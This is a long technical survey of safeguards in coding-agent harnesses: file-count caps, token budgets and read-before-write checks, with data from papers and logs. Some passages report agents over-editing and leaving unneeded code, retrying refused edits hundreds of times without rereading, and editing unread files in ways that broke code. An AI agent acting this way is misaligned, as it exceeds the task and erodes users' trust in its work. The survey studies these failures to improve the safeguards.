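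In *SWE-Touch* (2026), the developer patches for 25 selected DeepSWE tasks change 7.24 files on average. Earlier agent attempts at 90 of the tasks, collected in *SWE-Residual* (2026), changed a median of nine files, which may include tests and documentation. A cap of three files would probably rule out most of the benchmark's tasks, but these averages and medians don't show the maximum share of tasks that could be completed under each cap.

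As the cap rises, each additional file allowed also prevents fewer lost tasks. In *SWE-GPU-Bench* (2026), a cap of three files would permit about half of the developer patches, five would permit 75%, seven 90%, nine 95% and nineteen 99%. The largest patch changes 62 files.

These counts probably overstate what tasks need. On Pro, Goel and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna solved the same tasks with 9.0 separate blocks of code, compared with 12.4 for developers. In the real sessions, an agent wrote much of the code and may have over-edited, which would also inflate those counts.

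Agents used to fail most large tasks, so a cap would have prevented few completions. Deng and colleagues found that resolve rates dropped sharply as the number of files rose, although GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 still solved more than 10% of the tasks with ten or more files. A cap could block more completions by newer models. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 399 of the 731 Pro tasks. The developers' patch changes a single file in only about 100 of the 731, so at least 290 or so of the model's successes were on tasks where the developers had changed more than one file.

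### When the limit comes from an estimate

A limit matched to each task looks better than a fixed number because tasks differ so much. Even within one benchmark, *RealSWE* (2026), feature requests require editing five files on average, and bug fixes require three.

The estimate could come from an agent. Fattha and colleagues tested how well agents predict which files a fix will change, using 105 issues that each involved several files. They scored predictions with F1, which is 1 when the agent names every changed file and no others. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about 0.70 when it could explore the project over many turns, and OpenAI's Codex with a larger model scored 0.75. Both mostly missed new files and documentation, so a limit based on their predictions could easily be too low for a task that adds a feature.

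To illustrate the effect of errors in the estimate, suppose an agent can solve every task but always edits one file too many. The estimate is exact for half the tasks, one file too low for a quarter and one file too high for a quarter.

| Limit | Impossible tasks | Solved without the extra file | Solved with the extra file |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| The estimate plus one | 0% | 25% | 75% |
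| The estimate plus two | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With a margin of one file, the cap no longer prevents any tasks from being completed, but it loses half of its benefit. With a margin of two, it loses the rest. The benefit is small even without a margin. Luo and colleagues found that the median repair system they measured edited only 13% more files than the developers did, so a cap loose enough to avoid blocking any tasks would rarely block unnecessary edits either.

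### Models that solve more can leave more unneeded code

On SWE-bench Verified, models that left more unneeded code did not tend to solve fewer tasks, which makes a cap harder to defend. Goel and colleagues ranked models by resolve rate and by code necessity, the share of a patch's code blocks that the tests need. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved almost the same share of tasks (80.6% and 81.4%), but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per solved task and Gemini left 1.23.

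On DeepSWE the correlation was −0.59, so the models that solved more tasks tended to leave a larger share of unneeded code. The correlation was still −0.52 when Goel and colleagues compared each model with the others on the same tasks, so the pattern isn't just a result of stronger models solving larger tasks. It also appears within companies, with published correlations of −0.86 among the seven GPT models and −0.60 among the six Claude models, so differences between companies don't explain it either.

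This correlation between models doesn't show that a cap would lower success. The tests still pass without any one of the unneeded blocks, so those blocks are unlikely to be what solved the tasks. More plausibly, a model that handles more cases than the request mentions will both pass more hidden tests and write more code that no test checks. The effect of a cap would then depend on which cases the model drops when it has less room, which the correlation can't show.

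Code necessity also counts blocks, and a model can leave many unneeded blocks in a file that it had to edit anyway. Nor does a high resolve rate require so much excess. Kimi K3 solved 66.4% of the DeepSWE tasks with a code necessity of 0.822, while Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 68.1% with 0.730. (For the same reasons, the result on Verified doesn't show that a cap would be harmless.)

### The tests a naive cap would discourage

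A cap that counts test files has a drawback that SWE-bench's resolve rate doesn't measure, because the rate ignores the agents' tests. Of the successful Verified patches, 81.5% edited a test file, so at least that share would have exceeded a one-file cap.

The order of work makes this worse. In 52% of the patches that edited tests, the agent wrote all of its surviving tests after the last code edit the task needed. If the harness counts files as the agent reaches them, it will block the tests. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, wrote at least one test before the fix in 63% of such patches, so a cap could block part of its fix.

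Those tests are worth keeping. They caught 68% of the bugs that Goel and colleagues planted, and 22.7% of those that the benchmark's own tests missed. These additional catches came from 46 of the 271 tasks.

The agents' tests caught 73% of the bugs in needed code and 31% of those in unneeded code. But agents rarely checked that a new test could detect the original problem. Only 8.7% of the patches that edited tests came from sessions in which a test failed before the fix and passed after it.

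### A controlled experiment with token caps

The closest controlled experiment on caps limited tokens rather than files. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of enforcing a budget from the effect of telling the agent about it.

The main test used 136 short Python programs, each with a bug. The model received the program and returned a complete corrected version. It was then told how many hidden tests had passed and could try again, up to ten times. It had no tools, and the programs were not part of a larger project. The main model was Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open-weight model.

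The cap was 1,532 tokens, roughly enough for two attempts, and the harness ended the run if the next attempt would exceed it. The researchers ran every program four times under each of five conditions. One condition added a placebo to the prompt, a neutral sentence saying that the task was part of a batch of evaluations, because any added sentence might change what a model does.

| Condition | Resolve rate | Tokens per run | Variance between runs |
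|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, nothing added | 73.5% | 10,088 | 0.035 |
| Budget stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 | 0.039 |
| Cap enforced, nothing added | 53.5% | 630 | 0.059 |
| Cap enforced, neutral sentence | 60.7% | 602 | 0.050 |
| Cap enforced and stated | 57.9% | 609 | 0.057 |

Enforcement alone lowered the resolve rate by 20.0 points (95% confidence interval: 15.4 to 25.0). It also cut the tokens used per solved task from 13,720 to 1,179. Much of that reduction came from ending hopeless runs early. Without a cap, 136 of the 544 runs reached a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens, enough to account for nearly all the tokens used in that condition.

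Stating the budget did not improve the resolve rate over a neutral placebo sentence. The rate was 2.8 points lower with the budget stated (confidence interval −6.2 to +0.7), and 4.2 points lower under a tighter cap. A running count of the remaining tokens and three other wordings made no clear difference. Compared with a silent cap, stating the budget appeared to raise the resolve rate by 4.4 points, but the placebo raised it by 7.2. Without the placebo, the researchers could have concluded that agents benefit from knowing their budget.

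The cap also made results less repeatable, as the last column shows. Part of the added variation arises because the cap moved the resolve rate closer to one half, where pass-or-fail results vary most.

The resolve rate also rose with the size of the cap. On a second set of 18 programs, it was 63.0% with enough tokens for one attempt, 70.8% for two and 82.4% for four. The resolve rate of a weaker model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 11.1% without a cap to 0% under every cap, and all 108 of its capped runs ran out of tokens. But it succeeded in only four of its 36 uncapped runs, so this is limited evidence that caps hurt weaker models more.

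The 20-point loss does not transfer to file caps. Each of these tasks involves a single program, so a one-file cap would have caused no loss. An agent can also undo an edit and use its file allowance elsewhere, but it can't recover tokens it has used. After reaching a file cap, the agent can still read and revise.

Telling the agent about the limit might also work better for files. Nabi and colleagues suggest that disclosure could help when an agent can count exactly what remains, as it can with turns, and it can count files exactly too. Their method still applies to file limits. A trial has to separate the effect of the limit from the effect of announcing it, and it needs a placebo.

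### A trial of file caps

A trial could settle the matter by running the same agent on the same tasks in six arms, each with a separate allowance for test files.

| Arm | Limit the harness enforces | Addition to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Control | None | Neutral sentence |
| Soft budget | None | A limit of three files |
| Silent cap | Three files | Neutral sentence |
| Stated cap | Three files | A limit of three files |
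| Cap with extensions | Three files, or more if a search confirms the need | The limit and how to request more |
| Ideal limit | The developer patch's number of files | That number |

With the silent cap, the agent learns that there is a limit once the harness blocks an edit. The ideal limit isn't available in practice, but it would show how much a very good estimate of it could achieve.

The main outcomes would be the resolve rate and the amount of unneeded code. Comparing unneeded code only in successful patches would make the cap look better than it is, because the large tasks, where agents leave the most unneeded code, would drop out of the comparison. A fairer measure is the share of all attempts that solve the task and leave no unneeded code. On Pro, where only about half of even the developers' code is needed to pass the tests, the trial should also check whether removing a block changes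 the program's behaviour. It should also record the share of planted bugs that the agents' tests catch, half-finished changes, token use, and variation between runs.

SWE-bench Verified would be a poor source of tasks because a cap of three files would affect at most about 30 of its 500. A better sample would be 400 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE, with 100 in each of four groups: those whose developer patch changes one file, two or three, four to six, and seven or more. A team could then weight the four results by how common each group is in its own work. The trial should include a strong model and a weak one, with four runs per task in each arm, or 9,600 runs per model.

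Nabi and colleagues measured the effect of enforcement on 136 tasks, with a margin of error of about 4.8 points. If results vary about as much here, 400 tasks would reduce that margin to about 2.8 points and give an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of four points. That would not be enough to show that a cap causes almost no loss of completed tasks. Goel and colleagues had planned to accept a loss of at most one point in exchange for 20% fewer unneeded edits, but this was for a different remedy, which they never ran. Measuring a loss to within one point would take about 3,100 tasks, more than Verified, Pro's public set and DeepSWE combined.

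## How read-before-write checks work

A read-before-write check is a harness rule that blocks an edit to an existing file if the agent hasn't read the file, or if the file has changed since the agent read it. This guards against edits based on a guess about what the file contains, and against edits that overwrite something a person or another program has just written.

Several products have read-before-write checks. Feldman's *Fix stale edits*, a November 2025 change to the code editor Zed, makes an agent's edit fail if the file has changed since the agent last read it. Products differ in how much the agent must read and which changes cause them to refuse an edit.

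### The algorithm

The harness records each file the agent reads, along with a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file's content. If the content changes, the hash will almost certainly change too.

```
record = {}      # path -> hash of the content the agent last read or wrote

read(path, lines):
    content = file on disk
    if lines cover the whole file:
        record[path] = hash(content)
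    return the requested lines

edit(path, old_text, new_text):
    if path is not in record:
        refuse: "Read the whole file first."
    content = file on disk
    if hash(content) != record[path]:
        refuse: "The file has changed. Read it again."
    n = number of times old_text occurs in content
    if n == 0: refuse: "Text not found."
    if n > 1:  refuse: "Text occurs more than once. Quote more of it."
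    write content with old_text replaced by new_text
    record[path] = hash(new content)
    return the change, plus any errors a syntax check finds
```

This version ignores partial reads. Other harnesses record them but mark them as incomplete. Creating a new file needs no read, since there is nothing to overwrite.

The exact match serves the separate purpose of locating the edit and detecting text that the model has reproduced incorrectly. Updating the record after each write lets the agent edit the same file several times without rereading it.

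The agent never handles the hash, and evidence supports this design. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) had small language models propose changes to simulated infrastructure, such as restarting a job or granting a role. Each resource had a version number that went up with every change. When the check used the number the model had written in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe change. When it used the number the software had stored at the time of the read, none did. One model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had been shown in 43.7% of its proposals, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version.

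### A formatter runs between the read and the edit

Suppose dates.py contains the line `return datetime.strptime(text, '%Y-%m-%d')`, and the agent wants to change it.

1. The agent reads the whole of dates.py, and the harness stores its hash, 7c1e.
2. The agent runs the project's formatter, which replaces single quotes with double quotes. The file's hash is now b40d, but the record still holds 7c1e.
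3. The agent asks to replace the line, quoting it with single quotes. The harness finds that the hashes differ and refuses.
4. The agent reads the file again, and the record becomes b40d.
5. The agent repeats the request with double quotes. The hashes agree and the quoted line occurs once, so the harness makes the change and stores the new hash, e92f.

Here the exact match alone would have stopped the edit, because the formatter had altered the quoted line. Comparing hashes of the whole file also catches changes elsewhere. Suppose a colleague has just added a check for empty strings two lines above the quoted line, and the agent is about to add the same check. The quoted line is unchanged, so an exact match alone would allow the duplicate. The hash comparison blocks the edit, and the agent finds the colleague's fix when it rereads the file.

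The same comparison would also block the edit if the formatter had only sorted the imports. Zheng and colleagues measured such false alarms by pairing harmful changes with harmless ones. For example, an audit note and a failed validation both raise a database snapshot's version number, but only the failed validation makes the snapshot unsafe to put into use. The version check blocked 80% of the actions that followed a harmless or irrelevant change. The researchers chose the mix of changes, so this figure doesn't predict the rate in ordinary work. A false alarm is also less of a problem in file editing, where the agent can reread the file and retry.

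### Hashes and modification times

Some harnesses check whether the file's modification time has changed since the agent read it, which avoids rereading the content. But a file's modification time can change when its content doesn't. *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, an outside account of an earlier version of Anthropic's coding agent, reports that cloud storage and antivirus programs often cause this on Windows. That version therefore also compared the content when the times differed, provided the agent had read the whole file.

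A check based on modification time can also miss a change, because two changes within one tick of the file system's clock give the file the same modification time. *Aegis OS* (2026), which describes software for running several agents on one project, borrows a rule from the version control system Git. The software relies on an unchanged modification time only if that time is more than two seconds older than the copy it is comparing against. It compares newer files by content.

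Checking modification times instead of reading file contents can save worthwhile time across a whole project, but too little to matter for a single edit. In *Aegis OS*, reading every file in a 1,000-file project three times took 542 milliseconds, or about 0.2 milliseconds per read.

### The database method behind the check

The check is a simple form of optimistic concurrency control, which Kung and Robinson proposed for databases in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control* (1981). Databases that many users could read and change at once were usually protected by locks, which stop others from using a piece of data until the lock's holder has finished. Kung and Robinson argued that locks are often unnecessary because two users seldom need the same data at the same moment. Their method lets everyone proceed and looks for conflicts at the end.

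A transaction, meaning a group of operations that belong together, goes through three phases:

- **Read.** The transaction reads what it needs and makes its changes on private copies. The system notes everything it has read, which is its read set.
- **Validation.** The system compares the read set with whatever other transactions have written in the meantime.
- **Write.** If nothing overlaps, the private copies replace the originals. Otherwise the transaction starts again.

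In symbols, a transaction with read set R is valid if

W(t) ∩ R = ∅ for every transaction t that finished writing after this one began

where W(t) is the set of items that t wrote and ∅ is the empty set.

The phases correspond closely to read-validate-write, but the usual harness check differs from the database method in three ways.

When a transaction fails, a database reruns its code, including its reads. A harness can only send back a message, and the file is read again only if the model issues another read. If a transaction keeps failing, Kung and Robinson's system runs it once more while keeping all others out, which guarantees that it finishes. The simple harness check has no such guarantee.

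In the simplest design, validation and writing happen in one protected step, so no other transaction can write in between. A coding harness may check the file, ask the user for permission and write only after the user replies, which could take minutes. The earlier version of Claude Code checked once before asking and again immediately before writing. When Zheng and colleagues forced a change between a check and a write, the check was no better than none, and 45.5% of decisions were unsafe. When changes arrived at random times, at most 0.2% of decisions were unsafe, because the gap was short.

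The usual harness check covers only the file being edited. Suppose the agent reads dates.py and config.py, which defines the date format. Someone then changes the format, and the agent edits dates.py assuming the old one. The harness allows the edit because dates.py hasn't changed, but Kung and Robinson's test would reject it because config.py, which is also in the agent's read set, has changed.

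Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, built a system closer to the original. In STORM, several agents work in the same folder, and the harness refuses a write if any file that the agent has read has since changed:

observed version of g = current version of g, for every file g the agent has read

The refusal includes the current content of the target file and a list of the other files that are out of date. If the target itself has changed, the agent also receives the differences. The refused agent then gets a short reservation on the file, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

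| What changed after the agent read it | Quoted text only | Whole target file | Every file read |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line the agent wants to edit | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| The order of the imports in the same file | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| A setting in another file the agent read | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
| Code in a file the agent never read | Allow | Allow | Allow |

Wider checks catch more outdated assumptions but cause more false alarms. Even in STORM, two agents that edit unrelated functions in one file can block each other, and files that many agents need become bottlenecks.

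STORM's results don't clearly show how much the check helps. Agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled in missing code in 16 Python projects. On average, they passed 82.5% of a project's tests with STORM and 63.8% when each agent worked in its own copy and the copies were merged later. But with STORM, the agents also left comments explaining the purpose of each block. Without those comments, the average was 70.9%, so the check and the shared folder together account for only about 7 points of the 19-point improvement.

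### Three meanings of "validate"

In read-validate-write, "validate" can mean three different things, and the harness rule enforces only one of them.

The hash comparison shows that the file's contents still match what the agent read. A program can test this without understanding the code.

**The plan fits the code that depends on it.** An agent renaming parse_date to parse_iso_date can read all of dates.py and rename the function there while six other files still use the old name. The harness allows the edit because dates.py hasn't changed since the agent read it, but the project breaks. *Aegis OS* describes a similar case in which one agent changes a function on line 1 and another adds a call to the old version on line 40. The edits combine without a conflict because they don't overlap, but the resulting code doesn't work.

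LoCoBench-Agent's recommendation to verify dependencies before editing is about this kind of validation. A program could enforce part of it, for instance by searching for other uses of a function before allowing a rename. In general, though, somebody has to state what each change depends on. Zheng and colleagues wrote these dependencies as explicit conditions, such as "the snapshot has passed validation and nobody has promoted it yet". Their check blocked every unsafe change that the conditions covered and no harmless ones. But it let through all five hazards that the conditions left out, such as deleting data that another job had just started to use.

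**The result passes its checks.** This kind of validation runs after the edit and can range from a syntax check to the full test suite. A syntax check on dates.py would miss the half-finished rename because the broken code is in the other files. Tests would catch it if they run that code. *Aegis OS* runs a command the user chooses on an agent's private copy and discards the whole set of changes if the command fails.

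Version checks and tests catch different problems. An edit based on the latest version of a file can still break code that calls it, and tests can all pass even when the agent worked from an outdated version.

### Three implementations

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the strictest versions, part of a harness built to compare designs. It stores a content hash and requires a complete read, which must start at line 1 and cover the whole file in one request. The default request covers 2,000 lines. The agent must then quote the old text exactly, including spaces and line endings. To replace a whole file, it must also set a separate "overwrite" option.

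After an edit to a Python file, this harness runs a quick check for syntax errors, undefined names and unused imports. It adds the findings to the tool's reply but leaves the edit in place.

Under the strict rule, the edit tool must refuse every change to a file above the read tool's size limit. The read tool rejects such files and suggests viewing them through the shell, but shell reads don't count, so the agent can edit these files only through the shell. The harness also cuts tool results to 24,000 characters. If it records the read before cutting the result, it could count a long file as fully read when the agent has seen only the beginning.

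According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Claude Code before version 2.1.208 rejected edits to files that the agent hadn't read or that had changed since the agent last read them. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and older models must still read a file before editing it, but newer models can edit an unread file if the read tool is available and reading the file wouldn't need the user's permission. Claude Code now also allows edits to a file that has changed since the last read if the quoted text matches the current content exactly and unambiguously. The agent then receives a note that the file contains other changes.

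Anthropic allows edits to changed files on the grounds that matching against the current content keeps them safe. Matching does stop the agent from overwriting text it doesn't know about, but it doesn't prevent the duplicate check for empty strings, where the quoted line was unchanged but the code above it had changed. The note helps only if the agent acts on it.

The looser rule greatly reduces the reading that some tasks require. To rename parse_date in seven files, an agent can search the project, see each line that uses the name, and quote those lines in its edits. Under a full-read rule, it must first read all seven files, which takes 21,000 tokens at 300 lines per file and ten tokens per line, even if it changes only a handful of lines. Claude Code also accepts some shell commands as reads, including a search within a single file, so even an older model may have seen only part of the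 file it edits.

The programmer antirez, who created the database Redis, wanted to avoid quoting the old text at all. His agent runs a model on the user's own computer, where generating text is slow. His read and search tools give every line a number and a four-character tag computed from its content, as in this example:

```
10:Q8fA int count = 10;
```

To change the line, the agent sends the line number, the tag and the new text. The tool can then compare the tag with the line now on disk and refuse the edit if they differ. In practice, the agent also has to read the line first, because otherwise it would have to guess the tag. If each of the tag's four characters can take 64 values, a random guess has about a 1 in 17 million chance of being right.

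A tag takes about 2.5 tokens. Deleting 40 lines of ten tokens each takes 400 tokens if the agent quotes the text, but about 180 if it sends 40 tags and the line numbers and separators add two tokens each. Tags also lengthen every line the agent reads, which adds about 1,250 tokens for a 500-line file. They are worthwhile when the agent replaces a lot of text, or when output tokens cost much more than input tokens. antirez reports that edits became much faster and more reliable but didn't measure the savings.

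The check can fail on identical lines, because they have identical tags. Suppose lines 13 and 14 each contain only a closing brace, and the agent wants to change line 14. If someone inserts a line above them, the first brace moves from line 13 to line 14. Its tag matches, so the agent edits the wrong brace.

| | Fan and colleagues' harness | Claude Code, older models | Claude Code, newer models | Line tags |
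|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading required before an edit | Whole file | Yes, but part of the file can be enough | Often none | The lines to be edited |
| How the agent identifies the old text | Exact quotation | Exact quotation | Exact quotation | Line number and tag |
| Another part of the file has changed | Refuse | Usually allow, with a note | Usually allow, with a note | Allow if the line hasn't moved |

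### Repeated refusals

A refusal helps only if the agent responds by reading the file again. In one week in March 2026, the coding agent altimate-code refused 984 edits and other writes because the file had changed since the last read. The refusals came in 11 bursts averaging about 90 each, with one reaching 295 within five minutes. At first, the bursts seemed to happen because the agent kept sending the same edit without rereading the file.

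The check also had a fault. In the pull request *fix* (2026), the developer anandgupta42 examined about 4,500 errors from two days and attributed 54% of them to how the harness recorded reads. The harness had stamped each read with the computer's clock, then compared that stamp with a modification time set by the file system. The two clocks can disagree on network drives and on Linux running inside Windows, so a file could look newer than a read that had just taken place.

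One user's session had 782 retries on a single file. The median gap between the two times was 651 milliseconds, so a fresh read a second later would often have passed the check. The long retry loops therefore suggest a much larger gap in those sessions, an agent that didn't reread the file, or both.

The repair records the file's own modification time and raises the tolerance from 50 milliseconds to two seconds. With the wider tolerance, the harness treats the file as unchanged if a formatter rewrites it within two seconds of the agent's write. The rule in *Aegis OS* avoids this by comparing the content of recently modified files.

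A retry limit is a useful backstop. Fan and colleagues' harness sends a reminder after five identical calls in a row and ends the run after eight identical failing ones. This limit would have cut short a burst of 295 identical edits, but it wouldn't stop an agent that alternates between reading the file and retrying the edit, because each different call resets the count.

The wording of the refusal also affects whether a model tries again. Zheng and colleagues blocked 1,839 proposed actions that had become unsafe and recorded how often four small models retried.

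| What the model learned after the block | Tried again |
|---|---|
| The version had changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the state | 48.2% |
| The version had changed, with the current state | 26.6% |
| A required condition had failed, with the current state | 5.2% |
| Which condition had failed, and its current value | 1.6% |

These models had at most about eight billion parameters, and the tasks didn't involve code, so the percentages may not apply to the models in current coding agents. Still, the result supports sending the changed text along with the refusal, as STORM does, so that the agent gets it without having to request it.

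### Reading costs and outdated memory

Full reads can use many tokens. Reading a 2,000-line file at ten tokens a line takes 20,000 tokens, even to change one word, and rereading it after a formatter changes it takes another 20,000. The text then stays in the history that the model processes at every step. Over 50 further steps, a single read adds a million tokens, or $1.50 at the price Fan and colleagues used for Mistral Medium 3.5, before any discount for repeated text. In *File editing needs to be more robust*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user described failed edits that often made the model reread entire files, with waits of several minutes.

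Harnesses save tokens by removing old tool results from the history, so a recorded read doesn't guarantee that the file's text is still in the model's context. In Fan and colleagues' harness, a read stays on record for the whole session, so the agent can pass the check even after the harness has replaced the file's text with a short placeholder.

The agent's own edits cause a similar problem. The harness updates its record after each write, so the next edit passes the hash comparison even if the model quotes older text that is still in the history. According to a reply in *Cursor got no working re-anchoring*, another thread on Cursor's forum, Cursor's edit tools read the file from disk before applying a change, but the model may build its request from an older copy. The problem is most noticeable in long chats with several edits to one file. In both situations, the remaining safeguard is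 the requirement that the quoted text match the file exactly.

A check inside the edit tool also doesn't cover changes that the agent makes through a shell.

### No limit on the number or size of edits

A read-before-write check restricts when an agent may edit a file but doesn't limit how much it may change. In the original parse_date session, the agent could make all four of its edits after reading dates.py once, because each write updates the record. To also tidy a helper in format.py, it would only have to read that file first.

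The check also does not limit the size of a single edit. After one full read, an agent in Fan and colleagues' harness can replace an 800-line file in a single call. Preventing this would require a separate rule, such as a cap on lines per edit.

The check also does little to prevent the main source of unneeded code, which is the fix itself. If an agent has read the current file, the check will allow its fix even when the fix contains unneeded blocks.

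## Whether reading before editing improves the result

Agents solve more tasks when their tools help them find the right code and when a failed check stops them from moving on. It is much less clear that forcing an agent to read a file before editing it also helps. One team's logs show agents reading less while complaints rose, but a lot else changed in the same weeks. The controlled experiments are better evidence, although each one changed something else along with reading.

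### An audit of one team's logs

In April 2026, a long complaint that Claude Code had moved from a "research-first" to an "edit-first" style drew wide attention. LeadDev attributes it to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD. The developer benvanik published the audit behind the complaint in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the audit from benvanik's logs, which held 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls.

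| Measure | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits with no recent read of the file | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Whole-file writes, as a share of file changes | 4.9% | not given | 10.0% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The audit describes damage that a fresh read of the file could well have prevented. For example, the agent put new declarations between a documentation comment and the function it described, and duplicated logic that already existed in the same file.

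The drop in reads per edit overstates how much reading declined. Reads fell by a third, from 46.5% to 31.0% of all tool calls, while edits more than doubled, from 7.1% to 15.4%. The extra editing accounts for about two thirds of the fall in the ratio. A team that had finished studying its code and started writing more would produce a similar pattern. The rise in whole-file writes is also ambiguous, because Claude Code uses the same tool to create new files and to overwrite existing ones.

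The baseline is also small. If 72 edits without a recent read made up 6.2% of the total, the good period contained only about 1,160 edits, compared with more than 14,000 in each later period. Most of the January logs no longer exist. The work also changed, as the user ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project in February, and five to ten or more across ten projects in March.

The audit found no prior read for one edit in three, even though Claude Code refused edits to unread files at the time. Southbridge Research's *File Editing AI Assisted Code Modification* lists this among the edit tool's checks. Both can be true because the audit covered only the agent's "recent tool history", without giving its length. An agent could have read a file much earlier in the session, passed the check, and still been counted as editing without reading. If those edits did cause the damage,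 they did so with a read-before-write check already running.

### What Anthropic's account explains

On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced users' complaints to three changes. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team had earlier described another change, from February, on Hacker News (as bcherny). The audit's logs run from 30 January to 1 April, so only changes in effect during that period could have affected them.

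| Date | Change | Could it explain the drop in reading? |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Opus 4.6 launches with adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason | The timing fits, but the April account leaves it out |
| 4 March | Default reasoning effort falls from high to medium | Only the later part |
| 26 March | A bug repeatedly deletes earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour | Only in the last week of the logs |
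| 16 April | An instruction tells the agent to write less between tool calls | No, the logs had ended |

Reads per edit had already dropped to 3.2 in the week of 23 February, about three quarters of the way from 6.6 to 2.0, before any of the three changes in Anthropic's account. The March effort setting may not have applied to this team, because according to *The Claude Code Nerf*, Laurenzo replied that her team had been running at maximum effort for some time without any benefit.

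Adaptive thinking is a more plausible cause of the February drop. bcherny examined another user's transcripts and found no reasoning in the turns where the agent had made things up, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. But the audit's author wrote in the Hacker News thread that adaptive thinking had been off in his sessions too. A new model also came out the same day, and the audit doesn't separate its results by model.

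The audit attributes the problems to shorter reasoning. It estimates that the median reasoning length had fallen by 67% by late February, before Claude Code began hiding the reasoning from its logs. Cherny says that hiding it changed only the display. If an agent that reasons less both skips reading and writes worse code, forcing it to read might not improve the code.

The audit only compares one period with another, so its logs aren't enough to isolate the effect of reading. Like LoCoBench-Agent's read-first scores, they record what agents did, with no test results to show whether the work succeeded. A more useful analysis would take edits made by the same model in the same week and compare how often the user reversed those that followed a recent read and those that didn't.

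### A tool set with a read check against a plain shell

Fan and colleagues tested four models with either a full set of tools or only a shell, keeping the rest of the harness the same. The full set's edit tool blocks changes to files the model has not read. The tests used SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

| Model | Verified, full tools | Verified, shell only | Terminal-Bench, full tools | Terminal-Bench, shell only |
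|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

The differences are statistically significant on both benchmarks for Nemotron 30B, but only on Verified for Nemotron 550B and Mistral. Nemotron 550B solved more tasks without the read check, and its cost per Verified task fell from $2.33 to $1.11.

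Editing files without reading them doesn't seem to be why some models did badly with only the shell. Nemotron 30B kept calling tools that no longer existed, which ended 66% of its shell-only runs on Terminal-Bench. Mistral finished 32.8% of its shell-only runs on Verified without editing any file, compared with 1.2% with the full tools, and a read check can't help in runs with no edits.

The median size of the largest edit in a Verified task rose from 18 lines with the tools to 54 with only the shell for Nemotron 550B, but fell from 87 to 68 for Mistral. With only the shell, all four models returned less often to files they had already edited. Fan and colleagues didn't measure how many of the edits were unneeded.

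The full tool set combined the read-before-edit check with search tools, different instructions, and automatic error checking after each edit to a Python file. The instructions said the model "MUST" read a file before modifying it, so a model that obeyed would rarely have had an edit refused. The check also covered only part of the work, since Mistral sent 40.4% of its actions on Verified through the shell even when it had the other tools. Fan and colleagues say the comparison measures the whole interface, so the check's own effect remains unknown.

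To isolate the effect of requiring agents to read a file before editing it, a researcher could keep the tools and instructions the same and turn off only the harness's refusal of edits to unread files. The harness should still record every edit it would have refused. If such edits occur in 4% of runs, the rule can change the resolve rate by at most four percentage points, because it makes no difference to the other runs. Detecting an effect that small would take several runs of each task, because agents often solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

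### Better tools for reading and editing

*CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) changed how agents read instead of whether they read. It gave them one tool that fetches a function or class by name, and another that replaces, inserts or deletes one by name and rejects any edit that would leave invalid syntax. In one Django task, an agent with these tools and an agent with ordinary text tools both fixed the bug, but the first needed two steps to find the right method and the second needed 21.

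On SWE-bench Verified, the structured tools raised the resolve rate of five of the six models. Four gained 1.2 to 5.0 points. GPT-5-nano rose from 19.6% to 40.4%, largely because the number of runs that ended without a valid patch fell from 233 to 36.

Kim and colleagues then removed each structured tool in turn for two models. Costs are totals for all 500 tasks.

| Tools | GPT-5-mini, solved | GPT-5-mini, cost | Qwen3-32B, solved | Qwen3-32B, cost |
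|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text tools | 60.4% | $151 | 14.8% | $56 |
| Structured reading and editing | 62.0% | $102 | 16.0% | $46 |
| Structured reading only | 60.6% | $141 | 12.8% | $44 |
| Structured editing only | 56.8% | $109 | 8.2% | $65 |

Removing structured reading did more harm than removing structured editing. This supports giving agents good ways to find code, but it is weak evidence on whether requiring them to read helps, because the agents could still read files as text in every version.

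Both models also did worse with structured editing alone than with only ordinary text tools. Kim and colleagues attribute Qwen's result to the agent still planning to fetch code by name, then having to fall back on text search. They also write that the prompts were the same as in the baseline, so the agent's expectation would have to come from somewhere else, perhaps the editing tool's description. Part of the apparent benefit of structured reading may therefore come from avoiding an awkward mixture of tools.

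The most suggestive result comes from 60 tasks that Qwen solved with both structured tools but failed without structured reading. Without it, Qwen's text-replacement calls rose from 314 to 2,456, and the number of runs that used up the model's context rose from nine to 45. This looks a lot like Qwen was making edits to explore the code. But Kim and colleagues picked these tasks because the runs without structured reading had failed, and failed runs tend to be long anyway.

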